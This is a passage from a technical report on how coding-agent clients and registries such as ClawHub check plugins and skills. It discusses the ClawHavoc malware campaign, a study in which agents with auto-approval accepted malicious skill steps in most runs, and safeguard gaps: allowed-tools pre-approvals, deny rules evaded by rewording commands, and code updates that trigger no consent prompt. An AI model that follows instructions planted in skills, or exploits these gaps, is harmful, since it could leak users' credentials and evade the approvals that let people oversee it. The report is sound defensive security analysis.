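Companies can distribute these requirements from OpenAI's service, and Codex keeps a signed copy on each machine. As of June 2026, if that copy is missing or out of date and Codex can't reach the service, it fails open and starts without the cloud requirements. A company that depends on them should also install a local requirements file, which doesn't need a download.

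In ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, administrators can control plugins by role. Members can use plugins by default, but they can't upload them or create plugins with MCP servers until they're given permission. Administrators can also import a marketplace from GitHub, which ChatGPT syncs daily, so reviewing the marketplace only at import isn't enough.

### Copilot and signed VS Code extensions

GitHub makes the Awesome Copilot marketplace available by default in VS Code, the command-line client and the Copilot app. The marketplace collects community contributions, so a listing there gives less assurance than one in a directory where the platform has verified each publisher.

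Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace signs every ordinary VS Code extension at publication, and VS Code verifies the signature at installation. A valid signature shows that the package came through the marketplace and hasn't changed since. Because the marketplace signs with its own key, the signature doesn't show that the publisher approved the files, as NVIDIA's signature on a skill does.

Extension signing in VS Code doesn't cover agent plugins, which VS Code fetches from Git repositories listed in a plugin marketplace rather than as signed extension packages. If deploy's author put the skill in an ordinary extension, the signature would cover it, but in an agent plugin the skill gets at most a commit pin. Since Plugin4Shell, GitHub has not confirmed that Copilot checks those pins correctly.

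After installation, Copilot relies mainly on tool approvals. In releases from late 2025, the command-line client asked before using a tool that could change files or run programs, and the user could approve one use or all uses for the rest of the session. Users could also allow or deny particular commands and MCP tools in advance through launch options, with denials taking priority. VS Code also offered approvals that lasted for a workspace or for all future sessions. An approval for a shell command doesn't record which skill prompted it, so the problem with `Bash(curl *)` in Claude Code also arises here. Rules for MCP tools can name a server, which makes them the closest thing to a limit on one plugin.

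Administrators have more precise tools for blocking plugins than for limiting them. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a public preview of `strictKnownMarketplaces` for Copilot, which works much like Claude Code's setting of the same name. One related setting adds marketplaces for everyone, and another installs or blocks particular plugins. According to GitHub, a repository's defaults can't enable a blocked plugin or bypass the marketplace list.

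Administrators can use a separate allowlist to approve or block MCP servers by address, command or name. Acme could therefore permit the deploy plugin's skill but block its server. Like the Codex allowlist, this one controls whether a server can start but does not add limits on which files an approved server can read.

### Cursor

When Anysphere opened Cursor's plugin marketplace in early 2026, it required plugins to be open source and reviewed each one by hand before listing it. A reviewer can therefore read deploy's hook and script, which a scan might misjudge. Because the plugins come from Git repositories, their code can change after review, so installs need to be reliably pinned to the reviewed commit.

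Cursor's run settings determine how much the agent can do without asking. At that time, users could have it ask every time, run commands automatically in a sandbox, or run everything without one. The sandbox kept commands from writing outside the workspace or using the network, much like Codex's default, and users could exempt particular commands. The run setting applies to the whole agent, not to individual plugins.

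On team plans, administrators can restrict these run settings and offer staff a private marketplace.

### Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI's packages are called extensions, and users can install them from a GitHub repository or a local folder. Google runs a public gallery that automatically collects extensions from public repositories, but Google has stated that it doesn't vet or endorse them.

In releases from late 2025, the client asked for the user's consent before installing an extension, showing a summary that included the MCP servers and the commands that start them. When an extension was updated, the client asked again only if the summary had changed. The summary didn't describe the contents of scripts, so an update that rewrote `release.sh` would not have prompted a new question, though one that added a server to deploy would have. This partial check is still an improvement on Claude Code,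 which doesn't show its details pane again for updates.

Gemini CLI's sandbox was off by default in those releases, except when the user chose to approve every action automatically. When on, it enclosed the whole client, not only shell commands, so it also confined any local MCP server the client started. This is wider coverage than Claude Code's built-in sandbox provides. On macOS, the default profile restricted writing but left the network open, so a script inside the sandbox could still have sent out anything it could read. The sandbox applied to the whole session, with no separate boundary for each extension.

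Gemini CLI's system settings file lets administrators override users' choices, and one of its options blocks extensions from Git. This option matters more than it did a year ago for companies that still use Gemini CLI, because Google has decided not to fix Plugin4Shell there.

### How agents respond to malicious skills

Approval prompts and sandboxes would matter less if the models reliably refused harmful instructions. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) tested whether models refuse such instructions in Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source agent. The researchers worked with Transurban, an Australian toll-road company whose engineers had access to both agents.

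The researchers took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a routine step to complete before other work. They put one file at a time into a test repository and gave the agent a harmless request to review the available skills and then build a simple web app.

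Gemini CLI and Qwen Code both ran with every action approved automatically, so no person could intervene. Gemini CLI used the model gemini-3-flash, and Qwen Code used qwen3-coder-plus. Each run lasted at most 120 seconds, and 5,629 runs produced a usable transcript.

| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Agent accepted the harmful step | 95.5–96.1% | 71.6–74.0% |
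| Same, for commands that send data out | 95.5% | 38.5% |
| Runs in which the agent recognised an attack | 17 | 95 |

The lower figure in each range counts the transcripts in which a majority of three small language models judged that the agent had accepted the step. The higher figure adds cases in which the agent plainly committed to the step but the vote went the other way. For Qwen Code, the three models agreed no more often than chance would predict, with one putting its rate at 94.8% and another at 22.4%. A human check of a sample led to an estimate of 70.9% (95% confidence interval 65.6% to 75.7%), so the majority vote seems about right despite the individual models' errors.

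Acceptance here means the agent said it would run the command or confirmed that it had. The researchers could confirm execution in only one run. They attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive test environment, which is plausible but fits poorly with their earlier statement that 120 seconds was enough for the agents to reach and invoke the command. The results are good evidence that the agents were willing to follow malicious skills, but they reveal little about how much damage would have followed.

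Attacks rarely failed because the agents recognized a threat, which they did in only 112 runs (1.99% of the total). More often, they never mentioned the malicious step, or mentioned it and moved on to the web app. Qwen Code also declined the step 74 times as irrelevant to the task. Rejecting irrelevant steps would protect a user who asked for a web app, but perhaps not one who asked for a deployment and got a malicious command presented as part of it.

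The study provides little evidence about either agent's default settings, because automatic approval switches off the prompts that a default installation would show. The skill files were also placed directly in the repository, so no marketplace or consent screen could stop them. All the files used the same basic disguise, and other models might recognise it more often.

It does show that with the prompts turned off, the model was almost no barrier in Gemini CLI and an unreliable one in Qwen Code, so the remaining protection has to come from a sandbox. Automatic approval is reasonable in a disposable container that holds no credentials, but on a developer's own machine it gives any installed skill a good chance of running arbitrary commands.

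Yang and colleagues recommend that agents require human approval for high-risk actions, including shell commands. Codex's default is looser and requires approval only when a command needs to leave the sandbox. This should stop most attempts to send data out directly. It would do less against commands that gather information about the machine, which Gemini CLI accepted in 97.1% of runs and Qwen Code in 75.9%. Many such commands only read files, so they could run in Codex's default sandbox without a prompt. A later upload that the user approves could then send out the results.

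## OpenClaw and its ClawHub registry

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot (The Hacker News, 2026), is a self-hosted, general-purpose agent that people often connect to their email, calendars and chat accounts. It isn't mainly a coding tool, but it installs plugins in the Claude, Codex, Cursor and Agent Plugins formats, so a user could add the deploy plugin to it. Its installer has a separate capability consent step, in which the user reviews and accepts a plugin's capabilities before the installation completes.

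OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub, lists skills and plugins separately. Skills are instruction folders of the same kind that coding agents load. A native OpenClaw plugin is a JavaScript or TypeScript package that adds tools, chat channels or model providers to OpenClaw. Attackers used skills in the incidents of early 2026, but capability consent applies only to plugins.

### Malicious skills in early 2026

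In late January 2026 the security company Koi audited every skill on ClawHub. Koi (2026) found that 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious and traced 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By February 16 Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, and the new finds included fake security scanners.

A typical ClawHavoc skill, such as `solana-wallet-tracker`, had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section. There, the attackers told Windows users to download a ZIP file and run the program inside. The file was password-protected, which keeps automated scanners from opening it. They told Mac users to paste a script into the terminal, and the script fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the malware was hosted on other sites, a digest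 or signature check on the skill's folder would have passed.

Two of the remaining six skills were working search tools for a prediction market. Their author had hidden a backdoor around line 180 of the code, so a reviewer who read only the installation instructions would have missed it. The backdoor opened whenever the user ran a search.

According to Li and colleagues, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than one week old. Attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones. By February 5, the security team Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

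Antiy's total is higher than the one Koi gave eleven days later, so the two teams evidently counted differently. *Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of only 76 for ClawHub because it includes only skills that the researchers confirmed by hand, and they didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. They counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted a copy under a new name or author separately. The investigations all found that attackers could upload malicious skills in bulk, but no single total reliably measures the size of the campaign.

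### What ClawHub changed

ClawHub added a moderation engine and scans by VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus products, but these checks missed some malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in ClawHub and two other registries that advertised security checks.

The client had a related weakness. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41377*, OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31 warned the user when a plugin's security scan failed but still allowed the installation.

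ClawHub's current audits combine SkillSpector, the scanner NVIDIA uses for its own skills, with a review by its own system, ClawScan. Skills also go through A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawScan checks whether a release discloses its powerful behaviour and needs it for its stated purpose, rather than treating such behaviour as malicious in itself. A publishing tool like deploy might therefore get a "Review" status with medium risk even if nothing is wrong with it. A.I.G can't yet inspect compiled Python files, so for now ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them.

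The registry is still open to publishing, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Moderators can hide a listing or hold a publisher's future releases for review. ClawHub also checks daily for signs that a publisher is abusing the registry, and can act against the account automatically if the signs persist after a warning. These measures make mass uploads from one account harder to sustain, but they're weaker than OpenAI's requirement that publishers in its directory verify their identity first.

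Removal seems to work eventually. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined a snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills from April 20 and confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.9%. By July 15, only 23 were still identifiable in the registry's records, 19 labeled malicious and four labeled suspicious. The 0.9% share is far below the 12% that Koi found in January, though the two teams used different methods. The study doesn't show how many people had installed the skills before they disappeared.

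*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the results of three scanners on ClawHub in June: a language model, a static-analysis tool and VirusTotal. They disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. An earlier analysis by Koc and colleagues, cited in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), found that all three scanning tools agreed on only 0.69% of the skills that at least one had flagged.

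Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right, so Xiong and Zhang also had two people with security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged 61.06% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst flagged 21.67%. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could reconstruct, not to the whole registry. The reviewers flagged privacy and financial concerns as well as malware, so a missed skill wasn't necessarily an attack. Still, a clean result from one of the June scanners was weak evidence that a skill was safe. ClawHub has since changed its scanners, and the new combination may do better.

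### Installing a plugin from ClawHub

Suppose deploy's author rewrites it as a native OpenClaw plugin and publishes it on ClawHub. The user runs:

```
openclaw plugins install @example/deploy
```

OpenClaw looks for the package on ClawHub and, according to OpenClaw's *Install plugins*, stops if it isn't there rather than silently trying npm, where an attacker could have registered the missing name. This is a recent improvement, since OpenClaw's September documentation still listed npm as the default source for bare package names.

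Before downloading a community plugin, the client checks the release's trust record on ClawHub and prints the audit result with a link to the details. The client refuses the release if ClawHub has disabled the download or returned a blocking moderation outcome. A Review result is normally informational, and the installation continues. However, if the plugin is being installed through a Claw, an experimental package type that bundles a whole agent with its plugins, a Review result requires a separate acknowledgement.

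The client next downloads the package and checks it against the digests from ClawHub. For older releases without a digest for the whole archive, it can compare the SHA-256 digest of each file, and it rejects missing, changed or extra files. It installs the plugin's npm dependencies with their install scripts disabled, as Codex does when it fetches an npm plugin.

At this point, an operator can add their own check with an install policy, a local program that receives the location of the downloaded files and returns "allow", "warn" or "block". Acme could write one that permits only the releases its security team has reviewed. OpenClaw's *Skills config* shows that the policy is off by default. Once it is on, a crash, a timeout or an unreadable response blocks the installation. After a warning, the user has to type the plugin's name to continue, and OpenClaw then runs the policy again. The general-purpose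 `--force` option doesn't override any of these results.

OpenClaw next requests consent for the plugin's capabilities, then activates it. If the deploy plugin still needs settings, such as an upload address, OpenClaw installs it but leaves it disabled.

| Step | What stops the installation | What doesn't stop it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Trust record | A blocking moderation outcome or a disabled download | A Review result |
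| Digests | Files that don't match | |
| Install policy, if enabled | A block, a failure of the policy program, or a warning that nobody approves | Findings that accompany an "allow" |
| Capability consent | The user declines, or a script omits the required flag | |
| Activation | Existing settings for the plugin that are invalid | Missing settings, or a plugin that fails to start after OpenClaw has saved it |

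OpenClaw treats ClawHub and its own catalogue as trusted sources. For any other new source, such as npm, a git repository or a local folder, it shows a warning and requires the user to confirm. A script must pass `--force` instead. This option also allows an installation to overwrite an existing plugin, so someone who adds it to fix a failed reinstall may skip the source warning too.

A user can also install the deploy plugin from Acme's Claude marketplace, but only if the plugin's files are in the marketplace's own repository, because OpenClaw rejects entries in remote marketplaces that point to another repository. A marketplace that pins plugins from other repositories to reviewed commits therefore can't deliver them to OpenClaw users.

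### If an intruder controls the registry

ClawHub supplies both the package and the digests that the client compares it with, so the comparison can't detect tampering by an intruder who controls the registry and can change both. The intruder could also mark the audit as passed, and a new user's installation would then pass all of ClawHub's checks.

Existing users have slightly better protection because OpenClaw keeps the digest data from the original installation. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes, repairing a plugin still requires a review if its integrity or version has changed. But an intruder could avoid the old record by publishing a new version.

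The same release notes list support for signed catalogue feeds, with trust keys that the operator can configure. If the intruder didn't have the signing key, the client could detect a forged catalogue. But the catalogue's signature, like the Visual Studio Marketplace's signature on an extension, wouldn't show that the author approved the package.

The install policy is the only step an operator can keep independent of ClawHub. Acme's program could check `deploy` against the digest its staff recorded when they reviewed it, and reject the intruder's version.

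Official packages would be the most valuable target for attackers because they skip both the trust check and capability consent when a user installs them directly from ClawHub. An altered official package would therefore face fewer checks than an altered community plugin. Users might not hear about the ClawHub flaw that let attackers in, since OpenClaw's *Security* says the project doesn't publicly disclose vulnerabilities in the service by default.

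### What the user accepts

According to OpenClaw's *Manage plugins*, the consent screen shows the plugin's version, its source, the integrity of its files and any available trust information. It then lists the capabilities that the plugin declares:

- tools, hooks, MCP servers and skills
- chat channels and model providers
- command-line commands and backends
- configuration flags that OpenClaw considers dangerous

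The screen also shows which permissions the operator has granted for hooks, model access and subagents (helpers that the main agent can give tasks to).

For deploy, the user might see a tool called `check_site`, one hook and one skill. This is more useful than approving a name alone because someone who expected only a skill could notice the hook. But the list contains no files or network addresses and, like Claude Code's inventory of a plugin, doesn't show what the code does.

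OpenClaw gets a plugin's declared capabilities from its manifest, which it can read before running any of the plugin's code. It then computes a digest of those capabilities, called the review token. The token doesn't cover the executable files. OpenClaw records the package's integrity separately when the installer provides it, but an update can change the code without triggering another prompt.

| Event | Does OpenClaw ask again? |
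| :- | :- |
| An update adds a second tool | Yes |
| An update removes the hook | No, if the earlier acceptance is still valid |
| An update rewrites the code of `check_site` but declares the same capabilities | No, if the earlier acceptance is still valid |
| The user re-enables an unchanged plugin | No |
| The user updates a disabled plugin that now declares more | Yes, when enabling it |
| OpenClaw repairs a missing or damaged package | Yes |
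| The user reinstalls from a local folder | Yes, every time |

The third row shows the biggest gap. If an attacker stole deploy's publishing account and added password-stealing code to `check_site`, the update would declare nothing new, so OpenClaw could reuse the user's earlier acceptance. If the attacker added a hook, the user would have to accept the update, and declining it would leave the previous version enabled and unchanged.

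Asking the user after every code change would close the gap, but the user would usually see the same list and have no better basis for a decision. Rescanning the changed code or checking it against a local policy is better.

OpenClaw exempts the plugins it ships with, and verified first-party plugins in its official catalogue, from the capability review. It checks the package's identity against its catalogue and a verified source record, so a local copy of an official plugin still needs consent even if its name matches. The exemption doesn't grant account logins, operating-system permissions or approval for individual tool calls. Third-party plugins that users enabled before the consent step existed also keep working without a review until someone disables and re-enables them.

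A script can accept the capability list with `--accept-capabilities`, but the flag doesn't show that anyone read the list. Neither `--force` nor the `--yes` option of OpenClaw's repair command accepts the list, which prevents some accidental approvals.

### Disclosure and enforcement

OpenClaw enforces some manifest declarations when a plugin registers its functions. According to OpenClaw's *Manifest capability fields*, every tool a plugin registers must match the list in its manifest. A plugin that declares only `check_site` can't also register `delete_site`. OpenClaw also rejects undeclared policies that would run before tool calls with the same trust as OpenClaw itself, and ignores undeclared hooks that supply login details from external sources.

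These rules control how a plugin connects to OpenClaw, but not what its code does. The code inside `check_site` could read a private key and send it to a stranger without registering anything else. One of the declarations lets a plugin call OpenClaw's control functions. The documentation describes the rule for that declaration as a way to keep the interface tidy, "not a sandbox against malicious native plugins".

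Native plugins also run inside OpenClaw's own process, according to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*. No operating-system boundary separates them from the part of OpenClaw that manages the agent's accounts and tools, so a malicious plugin could try to read credentials from memory or interfere with another plugin. An approval prompt before the agent's tool calls wouldn't stop this, because the plugin wouldn't need to persuade the model to do anything.

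An operator who accepts deploy's capabilities is therefore trusting its code with everything OpenClaw can access. To limit the damage the plugin could do, the operator would have to confine all of OpenClaw, for example by running it under a separate account on a machine that holds few credentials. The agent and every plugin would then run inside the same boundary, as in Codex.

For plugins in the Claude, Codex, Cursor and Agent Plugins formats, OpenClaw reads the metadata but doesn't import the code into its process. The original deploy plugin would therefore have less direct access to OpenClaw's memory than the native version. Its MCP server would still run as a separate program on the same machine, as it does in the other clients.

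OpenClaw also supports only parts of each format. In September its list of supported components included Claude skills and MCP servers but not Claude's `hooks.json`. OpenClaw would show deploy's hook in the plugin's details but wouldn't run it. This isn't a dependable security limit, because a later release could add support for hooks.

### Which checks apply to skills

A skill that a user installs on its own gets several of the same checks, but no capability consent.

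| Check | Third-party plugin from ClawHub | Standalone skill from ClawHub |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Audit result before installation | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of blocked releases | Yes | Yes |
| Digest | Yes | On direct downloads, if ClawHub declares one |
| Install policy | If the operator enables it | If the operator enables it |
| Capability consent | Yes | No |
| Declared tools checked at registration | Yes, for native plugins | Not applicable |

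Skills inside a plugin appear on the plugin's consent screen, but the same folder published as a standalone skill has no consent screen. Capability consent would therefore not have applied to the ClawHavoc skills even if it had existed in January. Of the current default checks, only the audit could have stopped them.

Leaving skills out is partly reasonable because a skill runs no code inside OpenClaw and acts through the agent's tools, where tool approvals can still apply. But the ClawHavoc attack relied on people running the malware themselves, outside those approvals.

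A consent screen for skills would also have little to display at present. Xiong and Zhang searched ClawHub skills for signs of sensitive abilities, such as running shell commands or reading credentials, and found 153,986 matches. Only 450 came from fields where the skill's author had declared the ability. The rest came from text patterns, such as a web address or a block of shell code, which are too crude to serve as a list of permissions. For a consent screen to be useful, ClawHub would first have to require authors to declare what their skills need.

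Skills from two sources get weaker checks. OpenClaw can install skills from the external catalogue skills.sh, which it marks as outside ClawHub's scanning. It can also write its own, because by default it runs a background review after substantial work and can save or update skills based on what the agent learned. OpenClaw announces each change in the conversation and lets the user undo it, but these skills don't come from a registry, so there is no publisher's release to compare them with. If a malicious web page influenced the agent during that work, the page's instructions could end up in a skill that the agent loads later.

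## The allowed-tools field and limits for single skills

OpenClaw asks users to accept a plugin's capabilities, but not those of a standalone skill. The skill format has only one field that resembles a permission list, `allowed-tools`, where an author can list tools in the header of `SKILL.md`. The field lets the agent use those tools without asking the user, but it doesn't limit the skill to them.

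Agent Skills' *Specification* defines the value of `allowed-tools` as "a space-separated string of tools that are pre-approved to run". The field is marked as experimental, and support may vary between clients. The specification's example, `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, covers git commands, the JSON processor jq, and the tool for reading files.

The allowed-tools field pre-approves tools so that a skill can use them without prompting the user, but its name is easy to misread as a limit. Li and colleagues describe the field as naming the tools that a skill may invoke. In May 2026, Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK, a library for building agents, discussed it under the heading "Tool Restrictions". The SDK ignores the field, so developers have to approve tools in their application's own settings. Li and colleagues object that users can't rely on a declaration that one client applies and another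 discards. This inconsistency would be a serious flaw if the field were a limit, but ignoring a pre-approval is safer than applying it, because the skill's author then can't remove any prompts.

### A skill that lists only Read

The deploy skill could have this header:

```
---
name: deploy
description: Tests the site and uploads it
allowed-tools: Read
---
```

When a user asks Claude Code to release the site, the model loads the skill and follows its instruction to run `bash scripts/release.sh`. That requires the Bash tool, which the header doesn't list, so someone who had read the header might expect Claude Code to refuse.

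Claude Code instead treats the command as if the skill had no list. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, every tool remains callable, and the user's permission settings govern tools the skill doesn't list. In Manual mode, Claude Code therefore asks before running the script unless a rule already allows the command. It runs certain read-only commands, such as `cat` and `grep`, without asking, so the skill could still use Bash for those.

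Anthropic explains that if the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule for the whole repository. The rule applies in later sessions and doesn't name the deploy skill, so any other skill can use it.

A tool name without a pattern matches every use of that tool, so the `Read` entry may remove the prompt for files outside the project. The pre-approval ends when the user sends the next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the model's context.

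GitHub Copilot's command-line client treats the `allowed-tools` field in much the same way. According to GitHub, Copilot asks for permission before using any tool that the skill doesn't list. GitHub's sample skill lists `shell`, which removes the prompt for every terminal command. GitHub warns people not to list `shell` unless they have reviewed the skill and its scripts and fully trust their source. But the skill's author writes the list, so a user who installs the skill without opening `SKILL.md` may never learn that the list includes `shell`.

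### Deny rules

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A skill's `allowed-tools` list can't override the user's deny or ask rules. The table shows what happens in Manual mode when the deploy skill tries to run `bash scripts/release.sh`.

| The skill lists | The user's rule | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `Read` | None | Claude Code asks |
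| `Read` | Allow `Bash(bash scripts/release.sh)` | The script runs |
| `Read Bash` | None | The script runs |
| `Read Bash` | Ask for `Bash(bash *)` | Claude Code asks |
| `Read Bash` | Deny `Bash(bash *)` | Claude Code blocks the command |

The last rule matches the text of the command, so the model could still start the same script with `sh scripts/release.sh`. Anthropic cautions that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Denying `Bash` without a pattern is stronger, because it removes the tool from the model's context. A user can also deny `Skill(deploy)`, which stops the model from invoking the skill.

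GitHub's instructions for `allowed-tools` mention neither deny rules nor folder trust. A user's denials may override a skill's list, just as denials overrode approvals in Copilot's launch options, but users should test this before relying on it.

### Skills in an untrusted folder

A repository can also contain skills, in its `.claude/skills/` folder. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that such a skill's pre-approvals took effect only after the user accepted the project's trust dialog. By late November, Anthropic was warning in its documentation that Claude Code applies them even in a folder the user has never trusted, including when a script runs the client with `claude -p`. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed the client or corrected the description.

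The risk is greatest in automated jobs. If a company runs `claude -p` on code from outside contributors, a contributor could add a skill that lists `Bash` in `allowed-tools` and has a description that makes the model likely to load it. Unless the company had set deny or ask rules, the skill's commands would need no approval. A full plugin in the same folder would still need the user's trust first.

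Claude Code also lets an author put a shell command directly in `SKILL.md`, marked with an exclamation mark. Skills generally act only through the agent's tool calls, but the client runs these commands itself and inserts their output before the model sees the text. Claude Code checks each command against the permission rules and normally cancels the skill if no rule allows it. However, the skill's own `allowed-tools` list counts as permission. A malicious deploy skill could pre-approve `Bash(curl *)` in its header and include a `curl` command that sends away the project's password file as soon as the user or the model invokes the skill.

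Administrators can use `disableSkillShellExecution` to turn off embedded commands in user, project and plugin skills. If they set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, Claude Code 2.1.282 and later ignores `allowed-tools` in project and personal skills, among other sources.

Claude Code has a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, that does restrict a skill by removing the listed tools while the skill is active, until the user's next message. This helps a careful author prevent mistakes by the model, but a malicious author would leave it out. The field is also less portable than the pre-approval field, `allowed-tools`, which is part of the shared format. claude.ai rejects an uploaded skill that contains `disallowed-tools`.

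### What authors declare

Few skill authors use `allowed-tools`. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of 6,309 skills, 3,947 from the marketplace SkillsMP and 2,362 from ClawHub. The study excluded the most popular skills, which already get scrutiny, and those that nobody uses. A language model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read every file in each skill and recorded the abilities it found evidence for.

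Half of the skills showed evidence of running shell commands, 31% of using the network and 13% of accessing credentials. Only 770 (12.7%) of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any tools. The researchers checked those lists against the skills' files for five kinds of ability that tool names can express.

| Result among the 770 skills | Number | Share |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Left out at least one ability | 457 | 59% |
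| Listed at least one ability that the files didn't show | 304 | 39% |
| Matched the files | 166 | 22% |

(The first two groups share 157 skills.)

Pandey and colleagues contrast the first row with earlier research on mobile apps and browser extensions, where developers usually requested more permissions than they needed. On those platforms, an app couldn't use a permission it hadn't requested, so leaving out a necessary one would break the app. But a skill still works if its author leaves out Bash.

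The 59% figure is weak evidence that authors are careless or dishonest, because the specification defines the field as a list of pre-approved tools, not a full account of what the skill does. An author who lists only Read so that users still get a prompt before each script is being cautious, but the study counts that skill as understated. The 39% figure matters more for security, because unnecessary entries remove prompts. But many of those entries covered reading files, which an agent may need to do even if nothing in the skill's folder shows it.

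On ClawHub, 17.7% of skills with readable headers listed tools, compared with 9.9% on SkillsMP. But 88% of ClawHub's lists were incomplete, compared with 31% of SkillsMP's, so a reviewer can't assume that a skill's list is accurate.

The researchers also ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox. Among those that declared tools, 91 used at least one of the comparable abilities, and 54 of these used one they hadn't listed. This is weak evidence about the skills themselves, since most ran once, with no control run. In a smaller group with control runs, the agent used the shell and read environment variables every time, even without the skill.

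Pandey and colleagues work with Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and had no independent record of each skill's actual abilities to test it against. The count of 770 is the most reliable number because it depends only on reading headers. It is also consistent with Xiong and Zhang's finding that skill authors declared very few of the sensitive abilities in ClawHub skills.

Informing authors better wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the format has no term for reading credentials or environment variables. In late August, the standard's repository had four open proposals for fields covering credentials, environment access, capabilities or required permissions.

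### SkillGuard's manifest

ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, already had enforced declarations and could perform only the operations in their manifests. Li and colleagues describe them as the only widely deployed extension mechanism with that property. They point out that without a binding declaration, neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a sandbox is tight enough for a given skill, because the skill's developer never has to declare what it needs.

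Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, built a research prototype that adds such a declaration to skills. No client in this comparison includes it. A user can add it to Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI by registering a command in the client's hook settings. Each skill then needs a manifest, which for deploy could look roughly like this:

```
{
  "permissions": [
    { "capability": "file.read", "effect": "allow",
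      "constraints": { "workspace_only": true } },
    { "capability": "shell.execute", "effect": "allow" },
    { "capability": "web.post", "effect": "confirm" }
  ]
}
```

An effect can be allow, confirm or deny. Constraints narrow an entry, for example to files in the workspace or to certain folders. Capability names don't depend on the client, so SkillGuard needs a table for each client that maps the client's tools to capabilities.

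To test the vocabulary, two of the researchers read 1,260 skills from SkillsMP, 20 from each of its 63 categories. They found explicit actions on a resource in 784 of them. SkillGuard's list of 21 resource types covered 1,407 of the 1,408 resources they recorded. A manifest can therefore name almost everything skills use, but its entries may be too broad to stop an attack, since "Web" covers both the deploy skill's upload address and an attacker's server.

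### How it checks a tool call

SkillGuard uses two of the client's hook events. At the start of a session it loads a set of default permissions, and when the agent loads a skill it adds the permissions in that skill's manifest. Before each tool call, a second hook does the following:

1. It translates the call into a capability, such as `file.read`.
2. It looks for a matching entry in the session's permission list and checks the entry's constraints.
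3. If the call is a shell command, a small read-only agent examines the command and any workspace scripts it refers to, and works out which further capabilities they need.
4. It checks those capabilities too, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

In one test, an attacker added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step ran `file_backup.py`, which sent the document to an outside server. The small agent read the script and found that it needed to post data to the web. The skill's manifest didn't include that capability, so SkillGuard blocked the command. A rule that only matched the command's text would have missed the upload, because the command appeared to run an ordinary Python script.

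The user can approve a confirm entry once, approve it for the session, or deny it. A session approval keeps the original entry's constraints, so approving a workspace read doesn't allow reads of the home directory.

### Results for security, tasks and cost

The experiments used 50 cases from SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing malicious instructions. Some of these instructions blend in with the skill's normal work, and others are obvious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each attack and each legitimate task succeeded. The table gives the counts without and with SkillGuard.

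| Client and model | Blended attacks, of 50 | Obvious attacks, of 50 | Legitimate tasks completed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 29 → 29 of 41 |

Across the three clients, the success rate of blended attacks fell from 35.3% to 20.7%, and that of obvious attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. Codex accounts for much of the improvement and for the entire loss in completed tasks. It completed a fifth fewer tasks than before, a loss that Pan and colleagues call slight. They suggest that SkillGuard blocked legitimate steps that the manifests had left out. The completion figures come from runs with blended attacks, so they don't show how many tasks someone using only clean skills would lose.

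SkillGuard used 24.7% more tokens on average. Mean run times rose from 190 to 365 seconds in Codex and from 258 to 343 in Gemini CLI, where the agents tried other approaches after a refusal. In Claude Code, the mean run time fell from 338 to 193 seconds because the agent tended to stop once SkillGuard had blocked something. That reduction probably wouldn't occur in ordinary work with nothing to block.

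The researchers treat the security results as a lower bound because the tests automatically approved every request that a manifest declared, while a real user might refuse some. The results are a lower bound only if SkillGuard always blocks undeclared actions, as it did in the tests. Elsewhere in the paper, SkillGuard instead asks the user about undeclared actions, and a user who approved them could let more attacks through.

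### Who writes the manifest

In this design, the skill's author writes the manifest. In the experiments, two researchers wrote the manifests instead, using the safe version of each skill, which they could also run first. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.91). They wrote 171 entries, an average of 7.4 per skill, which implies about 23 manifests, so many of the 50 cases probably share a skill.

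The tests therefore represent a manifest written honestly for a skill that someone later altered. The ClawHavoc attackers wrote their own skills, so they would have written the manifests too and could have declared web access. To get the protection measured in the tests, a client would have to take the manifest from someone other than the attacker, or ask for approval again whenever the manifest changed.

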